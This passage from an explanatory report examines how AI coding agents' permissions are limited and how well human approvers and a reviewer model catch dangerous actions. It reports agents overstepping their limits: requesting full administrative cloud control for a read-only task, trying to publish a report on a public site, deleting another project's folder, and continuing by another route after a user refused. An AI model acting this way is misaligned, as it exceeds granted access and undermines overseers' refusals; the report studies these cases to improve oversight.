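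| | Parent agent | Sub-agent's role | What the sub-agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Logs, customer database | Logs, server settings | Logs |
| Actions | Read, delete, send | Read, restart | Read |
| Kinds of data | Internal, confidential | Internal | Internal |
| Forbidden combinations | Read and send | Read and restart | Both restrictions |

Budgets shrink in the same way. If the parent may delete 2 GB and has already deleted 1.5 GB, the sub-agent can delete at most 0.5 GB. Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can affect never increase along a chain of such steps. The proof covers only a single chain, so if a parent starts ten sub-agents at once, the company also has to make them share one budget. Otherwise, each could delete 0.5 GB, for a total of 5 GB.

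Surapani and colleagues found several proposals for reducing authority in this way, but they regard it as an idea shared by a few early sources rather than an established consensus. Researchers still disagree about how to describe a task precisely enough for a program to enforce the limits and clearly enough for a user to understand them. For example, the instruction "Find out why the disk is full" doesn't specify which files a sub-agent may open.

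### Two attempts inside Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic reported several actions that auto mode had stopped within the company. In one case, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Another agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

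In the billing case, the request was for a very small permission, but the agent chose the largest one available. A role that allows an agent to "assign cloud roles" may include both, and its name doesn't distinguish them. A tool that assigns only read-only billing roles could have prevented the mistake. In the report case, a harmless task became a disclosure because the agent could also reach an outside site. Anthropic doesn't attribute either attempt to an attacker, and both agents appear to have been trying to finish their work.

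The reviewer blocked both actions, so neither caused harm. Anthropic chose these examples to explain the benefits of auto mode and doesn't report how often such attempts occur. It also doesn't say whether the first agent's account had the rights to assign the administrative role. If the account lacked them, the cloud provider would have refused the request anyway. The cases show that agents try to exceed their instructions in ordinary work, but not how often their permissions would have let them succeed.

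### Narrow tools and separate credentials

Defenders of fixed roles can accept these examples and still argue that the fault lies with the tools. A company can replace a general tool with a narrow, typed one, which accepts only certain values for each argument. Instead of a shell, the commander's agent might have this tool:

`delete_old_logs(folder, minimum_age)`

The tool's folder argument must be one of five log folders, and its minimum age argument must be at least 30 days. Someone can therefore list everything the tool might delete and check that the list contains no refund records. Nobody can list everything a shell might do. The host can easily check a rule about the tool's two arguments, but Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a rule about broad aims may give it nothing definite to enforce.

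The tools also need separate credentials. The log reader should use an account that can only read logs, and the deletion tool should use one that can only delete files in the five folders. If a planted instruction misleads the agent while it is reading, the log reader's credential can't be used to delete anything.

Separate credentials also help with a tradeoff that Surapani and colleagues describe. Checks close to the server are harder to bypass than checks close to the model, but they have less information about the task, often only which account made the request. If each account can do only one job, that information is usually enough.

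In the strictest version of this approach, each part of the system could use only the objects it had been explicitly given access to. The system would enforce this with capabilities, the remedy Hardy recommended for the confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that uses capabilities all the way from the user to the tool.

Narrow tools would restore separation in the shell example, and a shared deletion limit would deal with the 80 small deletions. Harmful combinations are harder to rule out. Someone has to consider 15 pairs when there are six tools, but 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three when there are 40, and each new tool has to be checked against all the others. Notes passed between agents also remain a problem, because an agent can still follow a bad instruction using a narrow tool within its limits.

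The main drawback is that the agent can handle only the faults that someone anticipated. If a crashed program fills the disk with error reports outside the five log folders, `delete_old_logs` can't remove them. The engineer has to wake an administrator, even though an agent with a shell might have fixed the problem in a minute. Developers also have to write and maintain a tool for each kind of repair.

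In Muruaga's tests of stricter authorization, his system reduced the agent's usefulness score by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other, over 949 pairs of a task and an attack. His system restricts combinations and checks the declared task instead of replacing the tools, so narrow tools could reduce the score by more or less. The popularity of broad allow-rules suggests that many users would rather accept the risk than lose the flexibility.

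A company can keep some of that flexibility by moving the shell away from the live server. The agent could analyse a copy of the logs in a sandbox without network access or useful credentials, and reach the real server only through the narrow deletion tool. The commander's agent could then run any code in the sandbox without being able to restart a service or change permissions. However, the copy would take time to make and might contain customer data. Some faults appear only on the live server, and for those an administrator would still need a shell there.

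## Do approvers catch dangerous requests?

When an administrator approves a shell command on the live server, nobody else checks it before it runs. Some people therefore argue that a person must authorise every consequential action. Others reply that people who approve requests all day stop reviewing them.

US officials expressed both views at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. According to MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human has "always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies can keep a person involved at every step, citing cutbacks and limited contract support. He would give tools minimal privileges, monitor them continuously, and let them do the work and report back. The two may disagree less than it seems, because Phogat didn't specify how often the human must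 decide.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue more fully for keeping people involved. A request often leaves out facts that only the user knows, so even a perfect model couldn't always tell whether an action is what the user wants. Planted text that misleads the agent may also mislead a model reviewing the agent's actions. They also report that none of the 21 production systems they examined up to April 2026 relied on a model alone to judge safety, but this is out of date because Claude Code now uses a reviewer model by default. They concede that current approval works badly, because one coding task can trigger dozens of prompts.

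Trębacz and colleagues think those approval prompts are themselves dangerous because tired users loosen the limits. They found one settings file that always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with protections turned off.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran in either case.

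The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer model, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had refused. By subtraction, the testers and auto mode both caught 137 commands and both missed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
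| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have blocked 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands. That would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%. The gain is small because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%.

The order of the two checks matters more. If auto mode had reviewed each command first and the testers could have overruled its refusals, they would have released 800 of the 937 commands it blocked, assuming they made the same choices as in the study. People would probably read a request more carefully if it came with a warning, but Anthropic didn't test that.

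People also refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would explain part of the fall.

People missed about 83% of the commands even at the start, so fatigue can't explain those misses. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how compromised agents deceive their users, suggests one reason is that people who delegate a task tend to think about whether the agent has finished it rather than whether it is safe.

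### How far the result carries

Anthropic designed the comparison, decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and sells the product that performed better. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, whereas a developer might recognise the name of a production database and stop. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the study can't show whether people become more alert after they catch one. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, and someone who refused everything would have scored 100%. The study covered only developers' commands, which can be harder to read than a request to pay a supplier.

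These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate for any particular company. They are less likely to reverse the comparison with auto mode, because people would have to catch more than six times as many of these commands in their own projects to match it.

Auto mode's 89% also depends on what counts as dangerous. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) replayed 50 real sessions through auto mode and counted 291 calls that went beyond what the user had agreed to. In one, an agent working in one project's folder deleted a folder belonging to another project. Auto mode stopped 6 of the 291. The researchers note that it checks for actions that are risky in themselves, rather than for actions the user hadn't agreed to. But a payments company would also want to stop a deletion in the wrong folder.

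### Approval rates and flagged sessions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it thinks many users click through by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that approvers are inattentive. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect approver approves 99.9% of all requests. With the same mix of requests, an approval rate of 97% means that people refused 30 per 1,000, far more than necessary, but it doesn't show whether they refused the dangerous one.

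Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which suggests that they read some of what the agent shows them. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the figure doesn't measure how often they notice danger.

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity, such as deleting rows from a production database.

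Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed. People working on production systems might prefer manual approval, for example, and their mistakes would be more serious. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of them harmful, and the systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The harmful share of flagged sessions would then be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, although both modes were equally safe. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but adds little to it.

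### What practitioners do with requests

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

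About 77% of respondents said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Many said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full control of the machine (56.1%). One interviewee with a deadline three hours away described reading nothing and testing the result afterwards.

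These answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts and social media. People probably overestimate how careful they are. Still, the answers suggest that people pay more attention to requests that look unusual, but the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study appeared in the same kind of prompt as the harmless ones.

Two other studies looked at what people did rather than what they said. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on the files. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often review works.

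*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Written comments on the code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviews. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient overall.

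The agents' code may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to relax. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no measure of code quality. The median waiting time also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because reviewers had a longer queue. Reviewing code usually takes longer than clicking a permission prompt, so the two may tire people at different rates.

### Would fewer prompts help?

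If fatigue were the only reason people miss dangerous requests, they should catch more of them when they have fewer requests to review. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an independent, preregistered experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task.

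| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed some actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model passed all seven overreaching actions to the person, along with only three legitimate ones. People still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% when they judged every action. The groups were too small to show whether that difference was real, but the shorter list clearly didn't bring a large improvement. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if hundreds of prompts were cut to ten.

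The rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide in advance. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them. Yan concludes that "ask" isn't a neutral compromise, because it postpones the decision to a moment when people often agree.

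People in this experiment blocked over half of the unwanted actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's. The prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so people had more reason to be suspicious. Some of the misses are debatable. When people judged every action, 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68% of the overreach.

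### Would clearer prompts help?

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied what people saw before they decided. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

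The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
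| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version stated, in effect, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but left people to judge whether that broke the rule. Most of the improvement came from the added information. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

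With better prompts, people took about twice as long to decide as with the short description, found the work more demanding, and refused a few more harmless requests. Even with the best prompt, they approved about one unsafe request in four. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis, and outside a laboratory far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe.

More detail can also give people false confidence. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in long records of an agent's steps. A redesigned display raised their confidence, especially when they were wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes people who inspected an agent's code and ran tests without checking the assumption that mattered. One assumed the solution was correct because the available tests passed.

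Supervision helps in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight tasks alone on manipulative websites and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. People avoided more of the manipulation when supervising than when working alone, though supervising took attention. They were also watching one agent closely, and an administrator handling a queue of requests from ten agents can't do that.

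### Approving a plan or a boundary

Users are willing to reject plans, which suggests asking them earlier, when they can still change the whole approach. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends a "dry run" that previews the whole task before the agent starts, if the task is underspecified or consequential. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review among several ways to relieve the strain on action-by-action approval.

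But none of these studies measured whether people catch more dangerous actions when they review plans. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong argument in a later call. For example, a reviewer could reasonably approve "Remove old logs, then check free space," and the agent could later name the folder with the refund records as the one to delete.

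Approvers can also set a boundary, such as searches within one folder, so that the system asks again only when the agent tries to go outside it. Li and colleagues tested this with 16 people. When the prompt offered such limited permissions, people made them permanent in 46.3% of decisions. With an ordinary prompt, they gave permanent permission for a whole tool in 13.3%. The limited permissions let 41.9% of calls run without another prompt.

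That reduces interruptions without giving the agent access to a whole tool, but it doesn't show that people chose the right boundaries. Before the study, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

### What should reach the administrator

This evidence is a reason not to send every deletion, restart and shell command on the payments server to a person. In the earlier calculation, one request in 500 would destroy records worth $50,000, so an approver who caught half of the dangerous requests saved $50 per request. The saving falls to $13.60 at the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, and to $5 at 5%. If auto mode has already reviewed the request, the six extra catches in 1,053 save about 57 cents per request, which is less than the 92 cents a 33-second decision costs if the administrator's time costs $100 an hour.

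These rates come from one study of coding prompts, so the amounts are only illustrative. They still show why a person should review the few requests with the largest possible losses. If the records were worth $5 million, the small increase in the catch rate would be worth about $57 per request.

Fixed rules and a reviewer model can settle most requests. The administrator should review those that could cause serious, irreversible harm, and those that depend on something only a person knows, such as whether the finance team still needs a folder.

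The request should state the consequence in plain language beside the exact call. For the log folder, it might read: "Permanently deletes 40 GB, including refund records. No backup exists. The engineer asked only for more disk space." As with the earlier approval cards, these facts must come from the program outside the model. If the reviewer model has rejected the action, the card should show the reason, and overruling the rejection should take more than a single click.

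The administrator also needs more than one way to refuse. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from Codex. It then stopped asking and continued by another method, and he couldn't tell whether that method was consistent with his refusals. A queue could let the administrator refuse one command or rule out deleting those records by any means. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may have clicked out of fatigue.

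No study has found a safe number of requests. At 33 seconds each, 120 requests in a night would take 66 minutes of steady reading, while four would take just over two minutes. The testers' decline suggests staying far below 50 requests in a session, and Yan's results suggest that even a short list needs clear descriptions and firm rules.

A company can find its own limit by occasionally putting a fake dangerous request in the queue, as Anthropic did, and making sure that approving it runs nothing. If the administrator misses too many, the company can cut the number of requests or rewrite the cards. For code review, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating the reviewers and having someone recheck a sample from any long run of approvals, and both measures would also suit a queue.
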